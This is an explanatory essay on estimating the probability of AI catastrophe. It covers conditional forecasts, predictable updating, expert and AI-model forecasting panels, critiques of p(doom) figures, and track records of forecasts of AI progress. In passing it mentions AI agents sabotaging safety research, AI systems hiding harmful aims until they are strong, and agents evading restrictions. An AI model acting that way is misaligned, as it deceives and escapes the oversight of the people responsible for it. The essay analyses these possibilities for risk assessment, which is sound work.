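P(D) = P(R) × P(D|R) + P(not R) × P(D|not R)

Here are two invented forecasters, Ruth and Hugh.

| | Ruth | Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of self-improvement | 30% | 95% |
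| Chance of doom with it | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of doom without it | 1% | 4% |
| Overall p(doom) | 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 1% = 9.7% | 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 4% = 9.7% |

If self-improvement arrives, Ruth's p(doom) goes to 30% and Hugh's to 10%. Both are reporting what they always believed about this situation, so neither has changed their mind. A journalist who knew only their earlier, matching estimates might think Ruth had panicked. If it became clear that self-improvement would never happen, Ruth would drop to 1% and Hugh to 4%, making Hugh the more worried of the two.

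Self-improvement probably won't arrive overnight, so P(R) will mostly change gradually as news comes in. Each ten percentage points added to P(R) raise a person's p(doom) by a tenth of the gap between their two conditional estimates, which is 2.9 points for Ruth and 0.6 for Hugh. Hugh's P(R) is also already 95%, so it can rise by at most five points. If a laboratory publishes a result that is three times as likely if self-improvement is coming as if it isn't, both forecasters should triple their odds of R. Ruth's odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%, and her p(doom) rises to 17.3%. Hugh's odds go from 19:1 to 57:1, or about 98%, and his p(doom) rises to 9.9%.

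News can also change the conditional estimates. If AI agents were caught sabotaging safety research, Ruth and Hugh would both have reason to raise P(D|R). A reliable way to check AI-designed models would be a reason to lower it, and p(doom) could then fall even while progress was speeding up.

Nobody can tell from Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" whether he reasons more like Ruth or more like Hugh.

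### Rises that a person can see coming

The same equation limits how people can expect their own estimates to change. Ruth's p(doom) is 9.7%, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will rise by 20.3 points and a 70% chance that it will fall by 8.7. The expected rise (0.3 × 20.3) and the expected fall (0.7 × 8.7) are both 6.09 points. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, each weighted by its probability. If that average were higher than 9.7%, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate.

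A rational person can sometimes predict whether their estimate will go up or down, though some people conclude otherwise. Carlsmith explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), which he wrote after deciding that his 5% had been too low. Someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election will almost certainly go up to 100% when they open the newspaper. The average stays at 99% because there is a 1% chance of a fall to zero. Similarly, Hugh is 95% sure that his p(doom) will rise by 0.3 points, and there is a 5% chance that it will fall by 5.7.

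Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, gave Carlsmith an example in which a woman's estimate of her chance of dying will probably rise, even though she will probably survive. She is in a boat and thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, she will pass a sign saying so after a mile. She thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. She is 80% confident that she will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%.

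Carlsmith thinks that some people with a low p(doom) are in much the same position. If they expect very capable AI within decades and think it carries a small risk, they should expect to worry more as the AI gets closer. This holds only if they can't learn much about the size of the risk beforehand, just as the woman can't hear from a mile away how big the waterfall is. The increase in worry should also be modest. If she reaches the place where the sign would be, sees nothing and jumps to 50%, either she has learned something surprising about the waterfall or her earlier numbers didn't reflect what she believed.

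Carlsmith worries most about people whose estimates don't reflect what they would believe after seeing the AI firsthand. In 2023 he used GPT-6 as an example of a future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 seems far away and unreal, so they predict that they would put doom at only 20% if it were scary smart, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, their estimate jumps to 50%.

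A bet shows the cost of this mistake. While they still expect to be at 20%, they agree that if GPT-6 is scary they will sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect it to be worth $20. When the time comes they think it is worth $50, and they have to sell it for $30 anyway. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting.)

Carlsmith had made a similar mistake himself. His 5% included a 65% chance that people would be able to build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070, so his chance of doom given such systems was 5% ÷ 65%, or about 8%. This implied that if he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

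People may not be right to trust the fear they expect to feel later. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith accepts that whether to trust one's future self is a judgement call. He usually trusts his, who will have seen more, and says he would also do so if that future self were calmer. That seems right when the future self will have learned something, but less convincing when the only difference is that the AI is now in front of him.

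### A limit on how much more worried to expect to be

Carlsmith also gives a limit that applies to anyone's estimate. Suppose someone's estimate is *p*, and they think there is a chance *q* that it will later reach at least *x* times *p*. Those cases alone contribute at least *q* × *x* × *p* to the average of their future estimates, which has to equal *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their p(doom) will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

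This limit is severe for very small estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If they also think the next model will more likely than not be very impressive, its arrival can at most double their estimate, to 0.00004%. Carlsmith notes that Thorstad doubts whether estimating AI risk makes sense at all, which may matter more to their disagreement than the number. The same limit applies to very high estimates. Someone at 99.99%, the figure Roman Yampolskiy has given, should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever coming down to 99%.

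Liam Robins's estimate rose from 2.76% to 17.42% in fourteen months, a factor of 6.3. By this rule, in June 2025 he should have given such a rise at most a 16% chance. But the rule applies to changes made in response to evidence, and most of his rise came from replacing his method of calculation. Carlsmith advises people who discover a mistake to say "oops" and use the better number.

### Expert forecasts for slow and rapid progress

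In the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to be the direct cause of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panel members gave an overall probability and separate probabilities assuming particular levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

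| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly a fivefold increase in risk. The increase is exactly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, but more than twelvefold for 2030. An expert whose answers matched these medians would raise their estimate for the century from 5% to 10% on learning that progress had been rapid, and lower it to 2% on learning that it had been slow. This is a much bigger change than Hugh's and a smaller one than Ruth's.

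In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would be large enough to count. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

A forecast for the rapid scenario therefore includes a guess about how governments will respond. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

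The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI. Subtracting AI's 10% leaves 5% for other causes, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts apparently expected rapid progress to add a new danger without much reducing the old ones. Some experts questioned whether AI can be separated from other causes, arguing that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine.

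Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the panel's answers from the first and eighth surveys about how important AI will prove to be historically. It found that 74% of people stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down. Even so, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely description rose from 38% to 53%. People whose forecasts hardly changed may have expected the progress they saw, as Hugh would have, or they may have failed to react to it. The comparison doesn't show which, and it covers only AI's importance, which could be good or bad.

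### How much weight do the experts give to rapid progress?

The experts' overall estimates lie between their estimates for slow and rapid progress, so it is tempting to work out how likely they think rapid progress is. If *w* is the weight on the rapid scenario and the slow scenario gets all the rest, then

overall = w × rapid + (1 − w) × slow, so w = (overall − slow) ÷ (rapid − slow)

- For 2030, w = (0.3 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08), or about 24%.
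- For 2050, w = (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%.
- For 2100, w = (5 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 37.5%.

Both scenarios are about AI in 2030, so the weight should be the same whichever date the catastrophe question uses. The higher answer for 2100 is a sign that something is wrong with the calculation.

One problem is that the calculation ignores the moderate scenario. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute and several economists ran shortly before, using the same three levels of progress, the average economist gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. If the panel's experts shared those weights, their overall figures would imply a risk under moderate progress of about 0.3% by 2030, 1.9% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. These figures are plausible because each lies between those for slow and rapid progress. A 14% weight on rapid progress therefore fits the published medians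 as well as a 25% weight does.

The other problem is that the equation holds for each person but not for the medians of a group. In the invented group below, all three people give rapid progress a 10% chance.

| | If slow | If rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3% | 4% | 3.1% |
| Second person | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Third person | 0% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Median | 0% | 5% | 2% |

Applying the formula to the medians gives w = (2 − 0) ÷ (5 − 0) = 40%, four times what everyone in the group believes. This happens because the median in each column can belong to a different person. The panel's figures therefore fit a wide range of beliefs about rapid progress. The 24% for 2030 is close to the 23% in the panel's first report, but the 23% was a forecast of how panel members would vote, so the match does not confirm either figure.

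### What AI models forecast

Surveying a panel of people takes weeks, but AI models can answer the same questions every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs a weekly survey of four models, choosing those that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and including at most one from each model family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

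The models at the September 2026 launch were Fable 5.1, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, a version of the GPT-6 that Carlsmith had used as a hypothetical example. The models' median estimates for an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 0.3% and 2% from the human experts.

For 2050, the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median of four estimates is the average of the middle two, so if the median is 6% and neither of those two is above 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore gave estimates well above the human experts', while Opus 5's was slightly below. With only four models, replacing one can noticeably change the published figure even if nothing has happened in the world.

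The institute also asked the models how their estimates would change if AI improved faster than they expected. Each model forecast the highest score on the Epoch index six months later, in March 2027, and the median forecast was 176. Each model then assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, the estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

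The human experts' estimate for 2030 more than triples, from 0.3% to 1%, if they assume rapid progress. But their rapid scenario was AI that surpasses the best people at nearly everything, whereas the models' estimates were based on six months of moderately good progress. The increase therefore doesn't show that the experts' estimates are more sensitive to progress than the models' are.

The models' agreement may not mean much either. Two are from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four have access to what human forecasters have published. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models, without web access, the general extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged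 from 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models cited surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had written.

If so, someone who averages the panel's forecast with the models' may be counting the experts twice. Kauk also found that newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although they agreed more closely with one another. Estimates did rise with price, from 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end of the range to 13.2% at the most expensive end. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might have absorbed more of what worried people have written, and Kauk's data can't show which.

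### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

Ruth and Hugh disagree both about whether self-improvement will arrive and about how dangerous it would be. In a real group, how faster progress would change the spread of estimates depends partly on which disagreement is larger. The arrival of rapid progress should bring people's estimates closer together if they differ mainly about whether it is coming, but they will go on disagreeing if they differ mainly about its effects.

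Nobody seems to have separated the two properly for p(doom), but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did so for the economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. They asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

They used a standard rule for splitting up variance. If Y is economic growth and S is the scenario, then

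Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

The first term is the average uncertainty about growth that remains once the scenario is known. The second is the part that comes from not knowing the scenario. Karger and colleagues then split each term again, into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement between them. For growth in 2030 the result was:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
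| Economists' own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI was therefore about fifty times as large as disagreement about its progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters of AI's economic impact disagree about the AI and not about the economics. The economists did disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. But their median growth forecasts were fairly similar in all three scenarios, at 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid, so disagreeing about which scenario was likely added little to their disagreement about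 growth.

The split probably exaggerates the contrast. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement about which of those was more likely counts as disagreement about economic effects. They also point out that two economists may have imagined different things under the same label, such as excellent software with clumsy robots or equal progress in both. These problems could explain some of the 16.1%, but hardly a fiftyfold difference.

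Forecasts of catastrophe depend more on the scenario, since the panel's medians for slow and rapid progress differ by a factor of five. The closest evidence on doom itself is from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where experts and superforecasters disagreed less, but still disagreed, when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive. People's p(doom)s would probably still be quite different from one another after rapid progress.

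Most of the variation in the growth forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty. By contrast, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers the panel's early questions about AI progress and adoption, individuals' uncertainty and disagreement between them each made up about half of the total. The economists also became less certain about growth when they assumed rapid progress. The standard deviation of their combined forecast for growth in 2030 was 1.98 percentage points in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.49 overall.

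### A conditional forecast is not a causal one

The panel's experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. These forecasts show how much risk the experts would expect if they learned that progress had been slow or rapid. The effect of deliberately changing the speed of progress can be very different, so the forecasts don't establish that slowing AI down would remove 8 percentage points of risk.

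Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI arms race between two governments. A race raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%. It also makes both governments careless, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10%. The speed of progress itself does not affect the risk in this example.

Someone who learns that progress has been rapid should think there is an 80% chance that a race is under way, and put the risk at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. After slow progress, the estimate would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. These conditional forecasts differ by more than a factor of two, but a policy that slowed progress without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

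A conditional forecast can also understate the danger of forcing faster progress. AI companies might hand most of their research to their models only if they had found a good way to check the models' work. Rapid progress would then be a sign that this part of the safety problem was going well, and the forecast would be too low for a case where companies were pushed to the same pace without such checks.

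The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. Karger and colleagues subtracted the economists' forecast for the size of the US workforce under rapid progress from the forecast under slow progress, and attributed the difference, about 10 million lost jobs by 2050, to AI. They similarly warn in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways.

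Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by keeping the assumed capabilities fixed and varying the policy. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

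The experts also estimated the risk with two safeguards in place. One was to keep the weights of the most advanced models private and make the models harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. The other was to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the two together brought the experts' estimates back close to the original level, even with the more capable AI. If the experts are right, much of the fivefold rise depends on what people do about the new abilities. The estimates are still opinions about what the safeguards would achieve, but they address the question that a government would need to ask.

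Someone who only wants to know how worried to be should use the ordinary conditional estimate. When self-improvement arrives, Ruth should treat it as evidence about everything connected with it, including arms races and careless companies. She will also learn things she didn't know when she estimated 30%, such as whether governments have responded and how the first self-improving systems behave. The 30% is her average over all those possibilities, so her estimate on the day could reasonably be 10% or 60%.

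### Why rapid progress is only a stand-in for self-improvement

The panel's scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not who did the research, and rapid progress can happen with or without recursive self-improvement. Human researchers with enormous numbers of computers might produce AI that meets the rapid description. Conversely, AI systems might take over AI research completely and still not meet it, because their robots were clumsy or because good ideas ran out faster than the systems improved, as happens in the feedback model when *r* is below 1.

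The two overlap. In the version of the rapid scenario that the economists saw, autonomous researchers shorten years of work to months or days, and they could presumably work on AI as well. But that version also includes books good enough to win a Pulitzer and robots that can help in any home or factory, neither of which is needed for AI to design its successor. An expert who expects self-improvement in 2029 but useful household robots in 2040 could still give the rapid scenario a low probability.

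The cut-off date causes a larger problem for estimates that run to 2100. If AI is still only an assistant in 2030 and begins to improve itself in 2036, that future counts as slow progress. The experts' 2% for slow progress therefore includes the risk from later self-improvement, so it is not their P(D|not R). Suppose an expert thinks that, after a slow start, self-improvement still has an even chance of happening this century, with a 3.5% chance of catastrophe if it does and 0.5% if it doesn't. The average is 2%, the same as the panel's median, although self-improvement makes catastrophe seven times as likely.

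The rapid scenario may also include some futures without self-improvement, which would lower its 10% if those futures are safer. For both reasons, the fivefold gap between the scenarios could well be smaller than the gap the experts would give if asked about self-improvement directly. The Epoch index that the AI models had to forecast is an even less direct proxy for self-improvement, since it measures how well a model does on tests, regardless of who designed it.

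## Can a probability be trusted for an event that has never happened?

Nobody can check an estimate of P(R) or P(D|R) against past cases, because AI has never improved itself without people or caused a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that this makes the figures useless to governments. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by counting past cases, reasoning from a model of how the event would happen, or relying on personal judgement, and that all three methods fail for AI. They don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, or to researchers and companies making such forecasts for their own purposes.

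### Counting, modelling and judging

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice matters more in politics. When Greece seemed close to leaving the eurozone in 2015, a forecaster could have compared the situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. People have compared AI catastrophe with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether people will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

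A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress and the behaviour of governments. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but this assumption is much shakier than those about asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of such an AI.

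That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the written reasons of participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might produce. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run faster. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

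Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while exaggerating a tiny risk adds almost no penalty. Someone unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% can therefore expect a better score by reporting a figure in the upper part of that range.

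The objection about scoring is less serious than it looks. If the two values are equally likely, the rule rewards the forecaster for reporting the average, 0.505%, which is the figure they should give anyway. The concern about who becomes a forecaster is more serious, because no series of results will reveal a shared bias about extinction, whereas a few elections would reveal a bias towards incumbents.

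### What a government may ask people to accept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should have to explain the risk estimates behind its policies, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. The ban would hurt companies and users immediately, and the government could justify it only with a risk estimate that it could not explain to them.

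The exact figure can greatly affect such decisions. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. A government that believed the chance was 1% might consider halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI.

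One reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also make sense if it is high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, as they had written, if nobody can estimate that risk. The objection is fair, since "probably increase" is itself a judgement about probabilities. The burden of proof is also harder to assign than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A ban limits developers' freedom, but letting development continue may expose everyone else to a danger they never agreed to.

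### Calibration

A good record can sometimes justify trusting a forecaster's estimate without an explanation. If a superforecaster has given a 17% chance to hundreds of events and about 17% of them have happened, other people can reasonably rely on the next 17% estimate without knowing the reasoning behind it. Forecasters call this match between confidence and results calibration. Cosmos Institute objects that superforecasters showed their calibration on questions with short deadlines, plenty of similar past cases and regular chances to correct mistakes, none of which P(doom) offers. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the claim.

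Cosmos Institute also asks what outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. If AI goes well, the person who gave the estimate can point to the other 70%, and if it goes badly, there may be nobody left to assess it. This slightly overstates the problem, because a safe outcome would be some evidence for a lower estimate, though weak and far too late to be useful. Suppose one person gives doom by 2100 a 5% chance and another gives it 30%. If the century ends safely, the first person gave that outcome 95% and the second 70%, so the result favours the first by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1.

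Even a very long track record might not reveal that a forecaster overestimates rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower, which inflates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and result, it would take about a trillion.

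These enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. If the second forecaster answered only questions about very unlikely events, the exaggeration would show up much sooner. If someone correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But skill at forecasting coups and earthquakes might not carry over to AI either, which is the objection Cosmos Institute started from.

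### When starting assumptions decide the answer

A more technical objection is that, even if probabilities are subjective, the chance of an AI catastrophe is *non-canonical*, meaning that reasonable people with the same evidence would not reach similar estimates. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is *canonical*, even if nothing of its size has ever hit before, because astronomers agree on the laws of motion and every new sighting narrows the paths they all consider possible. On this view, estimates of AI catastrophe differ because people disagree about the mechanism itself, and rival theories can fit everything that has happened so far.

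A simplified example has two theories. According to the first, training gives AI systems harmful aims that they hide until they are strong, and the chance of doom is 60%. According to the second, developers and governments find and fix problems as they appear, and the chance is 2%. Nina thinks the first theory is 80% likely to be true and the second 20%, while Omar thinks the reverse.

- Nina's p(doom) is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 2% = 48.4%.
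- Omar's p(doom) is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 13.6%.

Then a year goes by without a catastrophe. If both theories predicted that, neither person has reason to change their estimate, and they stay 35 points apart.

A test result twice as likely under the second theory as under the first would bring the two estimates closer. Nina's odds on the first theory would fall from 4:1 to 2:1 and her p(doom) to 40.7%, while Omar's p(doom) would fall to 8.4%. After seven independent results of this strength, their estimates would be 3.8% and 2.1%. Astronomers can get evidence like this by pointing a telescope at the asteroid again. Evidence about AI is scarcer, and people may disagree about which theory it supports. If a new model finds thousands of unknown security flaws, Nina may see a system that could break into anything, and Omar may see flaws that developers can now repair. The same news could then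 push their estimates further apart.

The example also shows that the objection has limits. Nina and Omar can't justify every figure, because any mixture of their two theories gives a probability between 2% and 60%. Their disagreement would shrink if they agreed in advance on what a particular test result would mean.

### Reasons to give a number anyway

If a planet had never been struck by a meteor and its inhabitants saw an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they would be foolish to call their chance of extinction unknowable. They would have no past cases to count, but they would know how heavy objects behave. Defenders of p(doom) say that people similarly know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, and that all of it bears on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

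Critics answer that the inhabitants agree about physics, whereas people don't agree about what a superintelligence would do. This difference is important, but everyday knowledge still has some use. Evidence that AI agents already evade restrictions, or that competition makes companies hurry, is a good reason to reject a p(doom) of exactly zero, though it helps much less in choosing between 2% and 20%.

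A second reply is that anyone who makes a decision is relying on some probability, whether they state it or not. Suppose a $10 billion programme would halve the risk of extinction, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The programme is worth its cost if

p × 0.5 × 8 billion × $1 million > $10 billion

which is true whenever p is above 0.00025%, or one in 400,000. A government that turns the programme down must think the risk is lower than that, doubt that the programme would work, or have some objection that this sum leaves out, such as the loss of freedom that concerns Narayanan and Kapoor.

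This reply shows that a decision implies a limit on the probability, but the limit can be very loose. Someone who puts the probability at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 50% should both approve the programme. Cosmos Institute observes that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline probability for the next pandemic. A rough idea of the risk is enough to justify inexpensive, useful measures. A halt to all AI development would mean giving up far more, and the choice might depend on whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, which estimates of p(doom) are too unreliable to settle.

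Putting a probability on doom can also help people identify what would come before it. A sceptic whose p(doom) is one in a million and a worrier whose p(doom) is 10% might agree that an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a national power grid would make them both more worried. They can then each estimate the chance of such an attack within five years. Each person's current p(doom) has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. So if the sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance, it could raise their p(doom) up to a hundredfold, while if the worrier gives it an 80% chance, it could raise theirs to 12.5% at most. Within five years they will know whose forecast of the attack was better.

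### Forecasts of AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of test scores and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They add that the outcome must be well defined. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus had together given a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

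Some early results come from the 2022 tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' probabilities with what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
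| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. But better language models could produce all four, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. Even if the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four could be no higher than 2.3%, the figure for the least likely one.

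The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. So they seem to have underestimated AI in particular, rather than new technology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who gave any weight to p(doom) estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'. That advice looks weaker now, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

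In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, compared recent forecasts, including his own, with what happened. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

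| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on economic growth and employment | Most forecasters: not large by now | Not large so far |

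Todd chose which forecasts to include, so the table is not a fair sample of all predictions. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute has found similar errors on its own expert panel. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so one lucky answer would have added almost seven percentage points.

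An AI model nearly matched a later survey's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model three days before the survey closed.

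### The Millennium Problems

The Millennium Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, as Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

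On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the next day independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

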